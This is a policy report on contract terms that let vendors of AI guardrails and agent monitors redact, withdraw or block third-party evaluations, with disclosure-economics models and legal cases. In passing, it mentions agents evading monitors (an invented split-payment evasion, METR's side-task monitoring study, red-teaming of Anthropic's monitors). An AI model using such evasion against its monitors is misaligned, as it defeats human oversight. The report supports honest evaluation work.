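# Client Veto Rights in Co-authored Evaluations of AI Safety Products

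## The parties, the products and the three veto rights

An AI safety product is a tool meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI systems. When an outside organisation tests such a tool together with the company that makes it, the two sign an agreement on access, payment and publication. The agreement may also give the company some power over the published report, from reading the draft to stopping publication. A veto right is any contractual power of the company to keep a finding from readers, in whole or in part. The company can hold this power through a right to remove text, a right to withdraw before publication, or its role as a co-author of the report.

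### What the products do and who relies on the tests

A guardrail is a filter between a user and an AI model. It checks requests and answers against a set of rules and blocks those that break them, such as a request for malicious code typed into a bank's customer-service chatbot. A harmful-content classifier scores text or images for a category of harm, such as threats of violence, and the operator chooses the score at which to act. An agent monitor watches an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, and raises an alarm when the agent strays from its instructions.

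An experiment in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) illustrates how a monitor works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, gave agents an extra task to attempt alongside an ordinary one. A second model reviewed each agent's actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be pursuing something other than the ordinary task. Accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent, and METR also measured the effect of letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning. Readers therefore need to know which agent the monitor watched and what information it had in order to interpret a detection rate. A client that deleted only those details would change what the rate means without changing the number.

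Buyers use evaluations to decide whether a product is good enough for their purpose, and few of them have staff who could attack a guardrail themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption" of advanced AI in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). An insurer that covers losses caused by AI agents needs to know how often a monitor misses a harmful action before it can set a premium. Regulators need similar evidence when a company cites a safeguard as proof of care. AI developers also read evaluations, since they must decide whether a model is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says outside tests of whether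 safeguards work as intended are one input to that decision.

### The parties and their interests

The client is the company whose product or system is being evaluated, whether or not it pays. The evaluator is the outside organisation that designs and runs the test. Drafters who borrow terms from financial auditing should be careful with "evaluator", because a contract that mixes the two vocabularies could accidentally give the evaluator's rights to the client. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post from an audit firm, describes the roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. In that standard, the "measurer or evaluator" may be the same company that owns the thing being examined. The party that commissions the work has a separate role, as does the "practitioner", who is closest to the outside tester.

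A client wants a credible result to show customers. It also wants to keep its secrets and would prefer that a bad result stay private. The evaluator needs access to the product, money to do the work and a reputation for candour, and these needs can conflict when the client supplies the access and the money. Such payment is fairly common among the industry's leading companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the AI developer Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

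Readers of the report want the whole result, including the parts the client dislikes, but they do not sign the agreement and seldom see it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the system's developer or deployer, so that readers can judge possible bias and whether further testing is needed. Evaluators should disclose a client's veto right for the same reason.

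### One draft report, three ways to change it

An invented case makes the rights easier to compare. Tarnwick sells a monitor for AI agents that handle payments. Oldmere, an evaluator, tests the monitor with Tarnwick's help and writes a draft. On Tarnwick's own test set, the monitor flagged 470 of 500 harmful actions, or 94%. On a new set that Oldmere wrote, it flagged 305 of 500, or 61%. When the agent split forbidden payments into several small steps, it flagged 110 of 500, or 22%. The draft explains exactly how to split the payments, and an appendix reproduces logs from one of Tarnwick's customers, including employees' names. Oldmere concludes that no buyer should rely on the monitor alone to guard payments.

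A redaction right is the client's power to remove specified material from a report before publication. Suppose Tarnwick removes the employees' names and the instructions for splitting a payment. The report still includes the 22% that supports Oldmere's conclusion. If Tarnwick removes the whole split-payment test, readers see only 94% and 61% and will think the monitor catches most of what it should. This is a material redaction, meaning one that changes the conclusions readers would draw or how well they can check them. Removing the account of how Oldmere built its test set would also be material, even if every figure stayed, because nobody outside could judge whether the 61% was fair. A redaction summary statement is a published note saying whether the client removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on it.

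An early exit right lets the client leave the evaluation before the report appears. The exit is silent if the client can leave without the public learning that it took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that the AI developers in its pilot had this option. In the invented case, Tarnwick reads the draft and withdraws. A buyer looking for evidence finds only the 94% on Tarnwick's website, and cannot tell whether the product did badly in an outside evaluation or never had one. If the contract had allowed Oldmere to announce the withdrawal, the buyer would at least have had a reason to ask Tarnwick about it.

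A co-authored report names both client and evaluator staff, or both organisations, as authors. Co-authorship alone gives the client no veto, but a contract that requires every author's consent to publish does, because one refusal then holds up the report. The client can also shape the report through drafting. Tarnwick's staff might propose that the summary open with the 94%, that the split-payment result move to an appendix, and that the conclusion speak of "room for further tuning in complex workflows". If Oldmere accepted these changes, the report would still include every number, and Oldmere could truthfully publish a redaction summary statement saying that the client removed nothing. But Tarnwick would have gained editorial control, the final say over a report's analysis, wording and conclusions.

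### From notice to veto

A client may ask for many rights that are weaker than a veto, and an evaluator can grant them with little harm to readers. The client normally uses these rights during a pre-publication review, a fixed period in which it reads a draft and may comment or request removals. The table lists the rights from weakest to strongest.

| Client's right | What the client may do | Who has the last word | Veto? |
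|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the report shortly before it appears | Evaluator | No |
| Comment | Send objections and suggestions | Evaluator | No |
| Factual correction | Point out errors and supply proof | Evaluator, who must correct proven errors | No |
| Redaction in listed categories | Remove, for example, customer data or source code | Client or evaluator, depending on who applies the categories | Partial, if the client decides |
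| Redaction of any non-public information | Remove anything the public does not already know | Client | Partial in form, sometimes close to full |
| Approval | Refuse consent to the whole report | Client | Full |

METR's pilot used the weakest of these arrangements. The companies received a courtesy draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, with no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added information in response to their comments. A right to correct errors needs slightly more careful wording, because a client that decides what counts as an error can dispute any finding it dislikes and hold up the report until the evaluator gives way.

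Whether a client's right is weak or amounts to a veto therefore depends on who decides what it covers. Under the arrangement that Anthropic announced with METR in October 2026, Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within those categories. When the client makes that decision, narrow categories limit its power only to the extent that it interprets them narrowly.

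METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains a broader clause, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information in the review. A new test result is non-public until someone publishes it, so a clause this broad can cover the findings unless the contract excludes them.

Approval is the strongest of the three veto rights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, one of which requires OpenAI's "review and approval in writing" before publication. OpenAI says the review is meant to check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit refusals to those grounds. It also defines confidential information to include the assessor's own work product, so the findings are confidential by default and need permission to be published.

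A client with a veto may not use it, and may influence a report only through comments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block their review, which covered another part of the same risk report, and to redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

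### Why clients have a case for confidentiality

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for a client veto. A vendor's detection rules, training data and internal prompts may be most of what it has to sell, and a thorough evaluator will see some of them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make the same argument. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee on 4 December that redactions in a METR report had removed commercially sensitive information which "could accelerate other AI developers". White also accepted that the removals make METR's work hard for others to verify. The argument is sound for information that would help a competitor build something, but much weaker for a poor detection rate, which may reduce the vendor's sales but reveals almost nothing about how the product works.

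Security details raise a problem specific to tests of safeguards, because the most valuable finding is often a way around the product. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that publishing such work in full could give attackers step-by-step instructions. The department advises sending the working method to parties who can fix the weakness, such as the developer or a government institute, and giving the public a higher-level description that still lets readers assess the result. In the Tarnwick case, that means publishing the 22% figure and withholding the method. The same guidance also gives evaluators a reason to keep test questions private. If the questions become public, developers may train on them, and later scores will then be a poor measure of how a system handles new cases. A vendor that receives the full test set with the draft could tune its product in the same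 way.

Personal data can enter an evaluation through logs, support tickets and staff messages. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that internal messaging channels may mix safety-relevant material with personal information irrelevant to the assessment. Removing a name or an account number rarely affects a conclusion, so the client's claim over personal data is the easiest to grant.

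The need for access is the hardest reason to weigh. Without some promise of confidentiality, a company may refuse to show the evaluator anything that isn't already public. OpenAI says that non-disclosure agreements allow it to share non-public information with assessors, some of whom have had access to early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and models' reasoning traces for their tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers deep access instead of publishing material that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Companies also have legal worries. Charnock and colleagues point out that a court may be able to compel disclosure of incident reports and board minutes once a developer has shared them with an outsider.

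Even the existence of an engagement can be sensitive before a product launch. When METR tests an unreleased model, it puts the developer's identity in its most restricted class of information, open only to the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026). This sensitivity justifies silence while the work is under way, but does not by itself justify permanent silence about a client that left after reading the results.

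These reasons support confidentiality for particular material. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that the developer should have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control so that nobody removes a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The access argument is also weaker when the product is on general sale. An evaluator needs a frontier developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, but may be able to buy a guardrail like any other customer.

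### The nearest documented cases

There is little public evidence on joint evaluations of commercial AI safety products. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the wider business of checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Contracts are even harder to study. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects through public documents and had to infer their access and independence from outward signs, because the contract terms were undisclosed. Secrecy clauses can keep such terms from being published. In OpenAI's excerpts, for example, the definition of confidential information covers the terms of the agreement itself.

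The best-documented agreements are with frontier developers. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Some of this work is now done through embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. One case comes close to a product test. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent monitors and found several unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Commercial agent monitors do a similar job, but Anthropic's were safeguards for its own use, so there were no buyers who needed a score.

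That difference affects the bargaining as well as what is tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of frontier companies. A guardrail vendor usually has less power to shut evaluators out, but it may have more to lose from a single bad figure, since the tested product may be its whole business. The frontier agreements are good evidence of which rights companies ask for and which evaluators have accepted, but they cannot show how often a safety vendor would use the same rights to hide a poor result.

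## How much a veto changes what a published result means

A buyer who finds no outside report on Tarnwick's monitor has to decide what its absence means. Economists have studied this problem for more than forty years as voluntary disclosure. A seller knows how good a product is, can prove it, and chooses whether to do so. In some of their models the seller's right to stay silent does buyers no harm, while in others it keeps a large share of the bad news hidden. The result depends on what buyers know about what testing was done.

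### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but may not lie. If the box held three apples, the seller would gain by announcing "at least three", because buyers would then pay more. A buyer who hears nothing therefore concludes that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that the box holds exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number.

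The same argument applies to agent monitors, with the percentage of harmful actions a monitor catches in place of apples. Suppose every vendor has an outside result, buyers know this, and scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If buyers assumed silent vendors were average, at 50%, every vendor above 50% would publish. The silent vendors would then average 25%, so those above 25% would publish too, and so on until only the worst had any reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. In such a market, buyers would learn almost everything even if clients held a complete veto.

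Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Both arguments depend on the demanding assumption that buyers can tell whether the seller is withholding something. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom noted that the amount of data could instead be modelled as uncertain and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea.

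### When readers do not know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's future earnings. Economists now cite that paper for the mechanism that Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) restate in *Random Disclosure Costs*: a manager who has no information cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can pretend to be uninformed.

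When companies can withdraw from an evaluation silently, readers don't know whether the published results are complete. The report on METR's pilot, for example, names four participating developers, but a reader cannot tell whether any other company started and withdrew.

How much bad news can hide this way depends on how many vendors really have no result. Call that share q, and call τ the score below which a vendor with a result prefers silence. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and with no cost of publishing, the condition that Bertomeu and colleagues give for the cut-off reduces to:

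q(50 − τ) = (1 − q)τ²/200

The left side is how much the untested products, which average 50, raise the silent group's average above τ. The right side is how much the hidden low scores lower it. When the two are equal, buyers value a silent product at exactly τ, so a vendor scoring τ gains nothing by publishing. If half of all vendors have no result, the cut-off is about 41, so every vendor whose product catches less than 41% of harmful actions stays silent. Even if only one vendor in ten has no result, scores below 24 stay hidden. The cut-off falls to zero, and Grossman's conclusion holds, only when buyers are certain that every vendor has a result.

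In the model of Bertomeu and colleagues, each seller has a cost of disclosure that outsiders cannot observe. A vendor that keeps a good result private to protect a trade secret therefore makes it easier for other vendors to hide bad results without arousing much suspicion.

*The Ownership of Ratings* (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2007) derives two further conditions that must both hold for a client to hide results by suppressing a rating after seeing it. The client must be quite unsure of its own quality when it hires the rater, and outsiders must be unable to observe the hiring. A safety vendor will often meet the first condition, since a good score on its own test set is weak evidence of how its product will handle attacks that an outsider invents. The parties can prevent the second by announcing the evaluation when it begins, so that outsiders will notice if no report appears.

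### Silent exit in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluators test 100 monitors, of which 60 are good enough to rely on and 40 are poor. A good monitor passes with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.3, so on average 54 good and 12 poor monitors pass. A buyer who sees one of these 66 passes can be 82% confident that the monitor is good. The other 34 monitors fail, and only 6 of them, or 18%, are good.

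Now suppose that three quarters of the clients that fail withdraw without any public notice. Readers see 66 passes and, on average, 8.5 failures, so passes make up 89% of published results, compared with 66% if every result were published. A reader who treated the published reports as a fair sample would badly overrate the products on the market.

The 82% does not move, because no client leaves after a pass. The damage falls on products without a report. Add 100 monitors that nobody has tested, 60% of them good like the rest, and the market looks like this:

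| Group | Good | Poor | Total | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published pass | 54 | 12 | 66 | 82% |
| Published failure | 1.5 | 7 | 8.5 | 18% |
| Silent exit | 4.5 | 21 | 25.5 | 18% |
| Never tested | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| No report (silent exit or never tested) | 64.5 | 61 | 125.5 | 51% |

A buyer who knew that a vendor had left after a failure would give its monitor an 18% chance of being good. Without that knowledge, the buyer would put the chance at 51%, not far below the 60% for a product with no history. Other vendors' failures also hurt vendors that were never tested, because buyers lower their estimate for those monitors from 60% to 51%.

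The more untested products there are, the harder it is to identify the ones that failed and had their reports vetoed. If there were 20 untested monitors instead of 100, a monitor with no report would have a 36% chance of being good. With 1,000, the chance would be 59%, and a buyer would learn almost nothing from the missing report. Few joint evaluations of AI safety products are public, so a vendor that withdraws from one today is probably one of many without a published report.

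### Trying several evaluators

Silent exit does weaken the passes themselves if the client can then try another evaluator, as borrowers sometimes do with credit rating agencies. Suppose that evaluators' errors are independent, and that each client approaches up to three evaluators, leaves silently after every failure and publishes the first pass. A good monitor fails all three tests with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and a poor one with probability 0.7³, or 34%. About two thirds of the poor monitors therefore get a pass. Among monitors with a published pass, on average 60 are good and 26 are poor, so the chance that one is good falls from 82% to about 70%.

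That average combines very different cases. A monitor that passed at the first attempt is still 82% likely to be good. The figure is 39% for a monitor that failed once before passing, and 8% for one that failed twice. Readers who don't know the number of attempts can't tell these cases apart, so they have to give every monitor that passed the same 70% chance of being good.

A veto weakens a published pass less when the test is stricter. If poor monitors passed only one time in ten, a monitor that passed would have a 93% chance of being good with a single attempt and an 85% chance with three.

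AI developers have used repeated private testing on a public leaderboard, though for models rather than safety products. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real leaderboard showed that a company could gain even when its versions were identical, so part of the advantage was luck.

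### Showing only the favourable subtests

A redaction right can produce the same effect inside a single report. Suppose a report has five independent subtests, each for a different kind of attack, and a good monitor passes each one 90% of the time while a poor monitor passes each one half the time. The poor monitor fails all five one time in 32, so its vendor has at least one pass to show 97% of the time. A good monitor's vendor nearly always has one. If the vendor may show one result of its choice, a displayed pass raises the chance that the monitor is good from 60% to 61%.

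If the contract names a single subtest before the work starts, a pass on it raises the chance that the monitor is good to 73%. Half of the poor monitors fail that subtest, and the report has to show the failure. If the report includes all five subtests and the monitor passes every one, the chance is 97%.

Readers can partly protect themselves if they know how many subtests there were. Someone who sees one pass, and knows that the vendor was free to publish four other results, should assume that those four were failures. One pass in five leaves less than a 1% chance that the monitor is good. But this inference fails when space also limits what appears, as in a press release with room for one figure. In Milgrom's analysis of a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations, the seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest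 one shown. If the only result shown is a pass, the others could be passes or failures, so the buyer's estimate returns to 61%.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection in an experiment. A sender saw signals about a hidden value and could show a receiver at most one or three of them. The sender had either exactly that many signals, 10 or 50. With more signals to choose from, senders mostly stopped concealing evidence and picked the most flattering signals. Receivers became more sceptical as the total rose but still overestimated the value. Overall, selection distorted their guesses more than concealment did because it was far more common.

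Farina and colleagues conclude from the experiment that requiring senders to fill every available slot does little when they have many signals to choose from, because they already fill the slots with good news. A redaction clause that obliges the client to leave three results in the report, without saying which three, would have the same weakness. The participants also knew how many signals the sender had. Readers of a redacted report often don't know how many results there were, and may well do worse.

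A clever client will also leave some failures in the report. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that the sender's best strategy is roughly to choose an inflated claim and release enough data to look as if the claim were true. A vendor whose monitor passed 10 of 20 subtests could publish nine passes and one failure. The report would look candid, and its results would be typical of a monitor with a 90% pass rate. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a similar trick with trading records. If investors do not know how long a record is, its owner can present a shorter one with fewer low returns. If the evaluator publishes the list of subtests before running them, readers can at least see that ten are missing.

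### Sceptical readers, correlated results and unused vetoes

The calculations assume that tested and untested products are equally often good, that a pass depends only on quality and chance, and that readers know the rates. If confident vendors are more likely to volunteer, fewer than 60% of untested products are good, and a missing report is a worse sign than the table indicates. The calculation with three evaluators also assumes that the product stays the same. If a vendor repairs its monitor after a failure and then passes, the pass is legitimate, although readers would still want to know about the failure.

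More scepticism from buyers would help, up to a point. For a product without a report, a buyer who ignores silent exits keeps an estimate of 60%, and one who allows for them arrives at 51%. A buyer who treats every missing report as a failure would estimate 18%, which is unfair to vendors that were never tested. Yet if many buyers took this harsh view, untested vendors would have a strong reason to seek an evaluation, and a missing report would then more often mean a failure. Experimental evidence gives little reason to expect that much scepticism. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback, and that senders predicted this fairly accurately. A company that buys an agent monitor once every few years gets hardly any such feedback.

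Correlation between results helps the reader, because the client gains less by choosing which ones to publish. Evaluators who use similar attacks will tend to make the same mistakes, so a poor monitor that fails once will probably fail again. If three evaluators always agreed, the extra attempts would gain the client nothing and a pass would still mean 82%. If they always agreed on half of the products and erred independently on the rest, a pass would mean 75%. Likewise, a vendor gains little by choosing among five subtests that all probe one weakness, because together they amount to little more than one test.

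Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, quantified this for language models. They used 27 versions as their reference case because Meta had privately tested that many versions of one model before a release. Depending on how similar the versions were, 27 related versions needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity is also easy to overestimate. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the test questions but 0.46 for the combined score that determined the ranking, although a different way of resampling the questions raised the latter to 0.92.

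A veto that clients seldom use does little harm on average. If only one failing client in ten left silently, passes would make up 68% of published results and a missing report would mean 59%. If only one client in ten were willing to try three evaluators, a published pass would still mean 80%. There is some evidence of restraint. Farina and colleagues identified a minority of senders who declined to show flattering signals when the truth was bad, and Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial amount of bad news in companies' voluntary earnings forecasts. Anthropic also did not use its veto over METR's misalignment review, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed it. When a contract keeps exits secret, readers cannot tell from the published reports alone whether a record of nine passes in ten comes from excellent products or from many hidden failures.

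## Choosing between a joint evaluation and a test the vendor does not control

Anyone who wants a monitor tested must first decide whether its vendor has to take part. Oldmere could test Tarnwick's monitor in a joint evaluation, under a contract with Tarnwick. A bank considering the monitor, or the bank's insurer, could hire Oldmere instead. Oldmere could also buy a copy and test it like any other customer. Tarnwick has the most power over the report in a joint evaluation. If Oldmere buys a copy, Tarnwick has only the power its licence terms give it.

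### What each route offers

A joint evaluation can examine a product in more depth than a test the vendor does not control. Tarnwick can show Oldmere its detection rules and alarm thresholds, lend an engineer who knows why an alarm failed to sound, and supply a version that is not yet on sale. But Tarnwick also chooses the copy that Oldmere tests, so it could supply a "Golden Sample". The *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body of security vendors and test labs, defines this as a version built to be as good as possible, or to do well in a particular test, that the vendor does not distribute to its wider user base. Oldmere should check that its copy matches the one customers get.

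A bank that commissions the test can let Oldmere try the monitor on the bank's own payment system, where the bank most needs it to work. Before the sale, the bank can make Tarnwick's cooperation a condition of buying. But the bank has little reason to publish, since a report on what its monitor misses could help thieves. An insurer could commission the same test for several products and compare them, but it may prefer to keep the comparison from its competitors.

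Buyers who choose a test the vendor does not control must also judge the evaluator. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, has written criteria for hiring firms that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists some of the warning signs, such as stock attack collections passed off as original work and scores that nobody can reproduce.

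An evaluator that buys a copy of the product tests what customers receive. It can measure how much harm gets past the product but often cannot tell why, and it may set the product up badly.

| Route | Access | Depth | Speed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation | Internal rules, logs and staff, if the vendor agrees | Can explain failures | Slow to start, because the parties must negotiate | Whatever the contract leaves |
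| Commissioned by a buyer or insurer | The product in its working setting | Good for one buyer's use | Tied to the purchase | The buyer or insurer decides, within the licence |
| Bought on the open market | The same as any customer's | Measures failures, seldom explains them | Can start once the evaluator has a copy | The evaluator decides, within the licence |

### Licences that forbid publishing results

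Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after the database researcher David DeWitt. It gives the vendor a veto over evaluators it has never negotiated with.

Network Associates, whose products included McAfee antivirus software, put a notice on its disks and website that banned disclosing any benchmark result without its prior written approval or publishing any review without its consent. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* reproduces the wording. The company tried to use the ban to suppress an online magazine's comparison of six firewalls, and New York's attorney general sued.

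In January 2003 Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled against Network Associates. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003), the court agreed that the ban was unenforceable because it was in a separate notice from the licence agreement. Bowman (2003) reported in *Court* that Shafer also found the ban deceptive because it implied that reviewers would be breaking the law. CRN's *Judge Orders Network Associates To Drop Speech Ban* reports that she issued a permanent injunction against the wording. She had not yet ruled on damages.

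The ruling helps evaluators less than it appears to, because a vendor can put the ban in the licence itself instead of a separate notice, and the case leaves open whether a court would then enforce it. An evaluator who plans to buy a guardrail and publish the results should have a lawyer read the licence first.

### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

The dispute between the testing firm NSS Labs and the security company CrowdStrike began with a joint evaluation. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on companies' computers, and to report the results privately. The contract barred NSS from keeping CrowdStrike's confidential information for a public test, or releasing information about the product, without separate written approval. CrowdStrike objected to the quality of the private tests, in which Falcon had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype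 as malicious, and later ended them. NSS got another copy of Falcon through a reseller, tested it and prepared to publish the results at a conference in February 2017.

In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, CrowdStrike asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware to stop NSS's report on Falcon. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred outsiders from using Falcon and prohibited "any competitive analysis" of it. The court refused. The judge was not convinced that NSS had used confidential information from the private test, and found no trade secrets in the report, which described how Falcon coped with different threats but not how it detected them. If anyone had broken the standard terms, it was the company that supplied NSS with a copy of Falcon. The judge added that CrowdStrike could rebut a wrong result in public, and that buyers would benefit from the exchange.

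The court also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in form contracts that restrict performance assessments. It used the Act as evidence of the public interest and did not decide whether CrowdStrike's terms were void. Because the Act covers only form contracts, an evaluator that gives up its right to publish in an individually negotiated agreement is in a weaker position. The veto in a joint evaluation may therefore be easier to enforce than a ban in a licence.

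The result that the court allowed NSS to publish turned out to be wrong. In May 2019 NSS reached a confidential settlement with CrowdStrike, retracted the result and apologised. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS's explanation that its testing was incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon "with prevention capabilities enabled". A retraction negotiated in a settlement is weaker evidence than an independent re-examination, but the error NSS described is specific and easy to make when testing a purchased copy.

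Such errors mostly hurt good products by making them fail. In the invented market of 100 monitors, suppose the evaluator misconfigures one in five, and a misconfigured good monitor passes only as often as a poor one. The share of good monitors then rises from 18% to 32% among those that fail, but falls only from 82% to 80% among those that pass. Letting the vendor check the configuration before the test would prevent most of this damage, and doesn't require a veto.

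### Notice and comment under the AMTSO standard

The AMTSO standard lets vendors check a test and object to it. Under the 2019 version, a tester must notify vendors of its test plan between five business days and two months before the test begins. A vendor may then take "Participant" status, which guarantees it certain rights in return for formal assurances to AMTSO. If the vendor declines, the tester can still include its product. Vendors may also post comments on the plan or the results on AMTSO's website, so readers can see the objection beside the finding.

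The standard is still in use, now in version 1.3. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight products in a test by the lab MRG Effitas. Only two of the vendors became participants, but the lab tested all eight products. It gave notice on 20 May, began on 26 May and published on 24 August. Vendors could comment throughout that time and for eight days afterwards.

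NSS objected to advance notice. In September 2018 it sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that they had conspired to boycott it. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, NSS argued that telling vendors how it would test their products was like handing out the answers before an exam. The objection is strong if the plan reveals the test cases, but much weaker if it gives only the categories of attack, the scoring rules and the dates.

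In the same suit, the U.S. Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO, which writes the testing rules, qualified for an antitrust protection reserved for standards bodies with a balance of interests. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the department cited AMTSO's own concession that vendors outnumbered testers among its members.

No court settled either point. The judge dismissed NSS's claims in August 2019, partly because NSS had not shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market. NSS filed an amended complaint in October and dropped the case in December, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec. NSS closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic, but former employees told TechTarget that its troubles had started well before (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*).

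Before it closed, NSS also changed how it reported poor results. Its 2019 test of similar products omitted the names of vendors with low scores, a policy its chief executive called "promote, not demote". Readers could learn that some products had done badly but not which ones. A test that vendors do not control therefore does not guarantee that buyers will see the failures, because the evaluator may have its own commercial reasons to hide them.

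### Current tests of guardrails

The test lab SecureIQLab has applied the AMTSO approach to guardrails. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products that the lab considered testing, from vendors including Cloudflare, Google and Palo Alto Networks. The methodology excludes stand-alone firewalls for AI agents, so a product like Tarnwick's would probably fall outside its scope.

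The plan has 32 test scenarios, eight of which check whether a guardrail wrongly blocks harmless content. A product earns full marks for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for only blocking it, and 25% for only logging it. SecureIQLab starts from the vendor's recommended default settings and allows feedback on the configuration before testing begins. These steps address the kind of error NSS admitted in the CrowdStrike case.

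Vendors can take part voluntarily, or SecureIQLab can buy their products. Each participating vendor sees its results before publication and has two weeks to dispute them with evidence. SecureIQLab retests only where it confirms a configuration error, and it keeps the final say over scores and editorial control over what it publishes. The timetable ran from 1 April to a planned publication date of 20 July 2026. Testing took five of the sixteen weeks, and most of the rest was set aside for installation, configuration and disputes, so consulting vendors takes considerable time.

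A vendor may ask to opt out, but only if its product is out of scope or not generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publication would not serve the public interest. The third ground is vague, but the lab, not the vendor, decides whether it applies. A vendor that opts out after testing still appears in the results as "Tested, not published".

NSS Labs has also returned, led by its founder and owned by its senior partners and executives. In April 2026 it released a method for testing guardrails and similar products and invited vendors to comment on it (NSS Labs, 2026). Vendors do not see all the test cases in advance, which answers the objection NSS once raised against AMTSO. However, the tests follow each product's publicly documented features, and the results highlight the capabilities it supports. A vendor that documents little may therefore face fewer tests, so buyers should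 check what the report leaves out as well as the scores.

Vendors can also influence an evaluator's methods for testing guardrails before it tests any particular product. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) describes a white paper on testing guardrails that NSS produced with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. F5 sells one of the products on SecureIQLab's list. A vendor that helps choose the tests can favour its own strengths even if it has no right over the report, though F5's engineers may well know which tests are realistic. An evaluator that accepts such help should disclose which vendors helped and whether it later tested their products.

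Of the examples in this report, these published terms are the closest to an agreement to jointly evaluate a commercial AI safety product. CrowdStrike's private contract with NSS gave the client far more power, but it covered conventional security software.

### The proposed safe harbour

An evaluator who buys an AI product can still lose access to it, because many of these products run as online services and the vendor can close the evaluator's account. In a guardrail test, attacks that get past the guardrail also reach the AI model behind it, and the model's developer may treat them as misuse.

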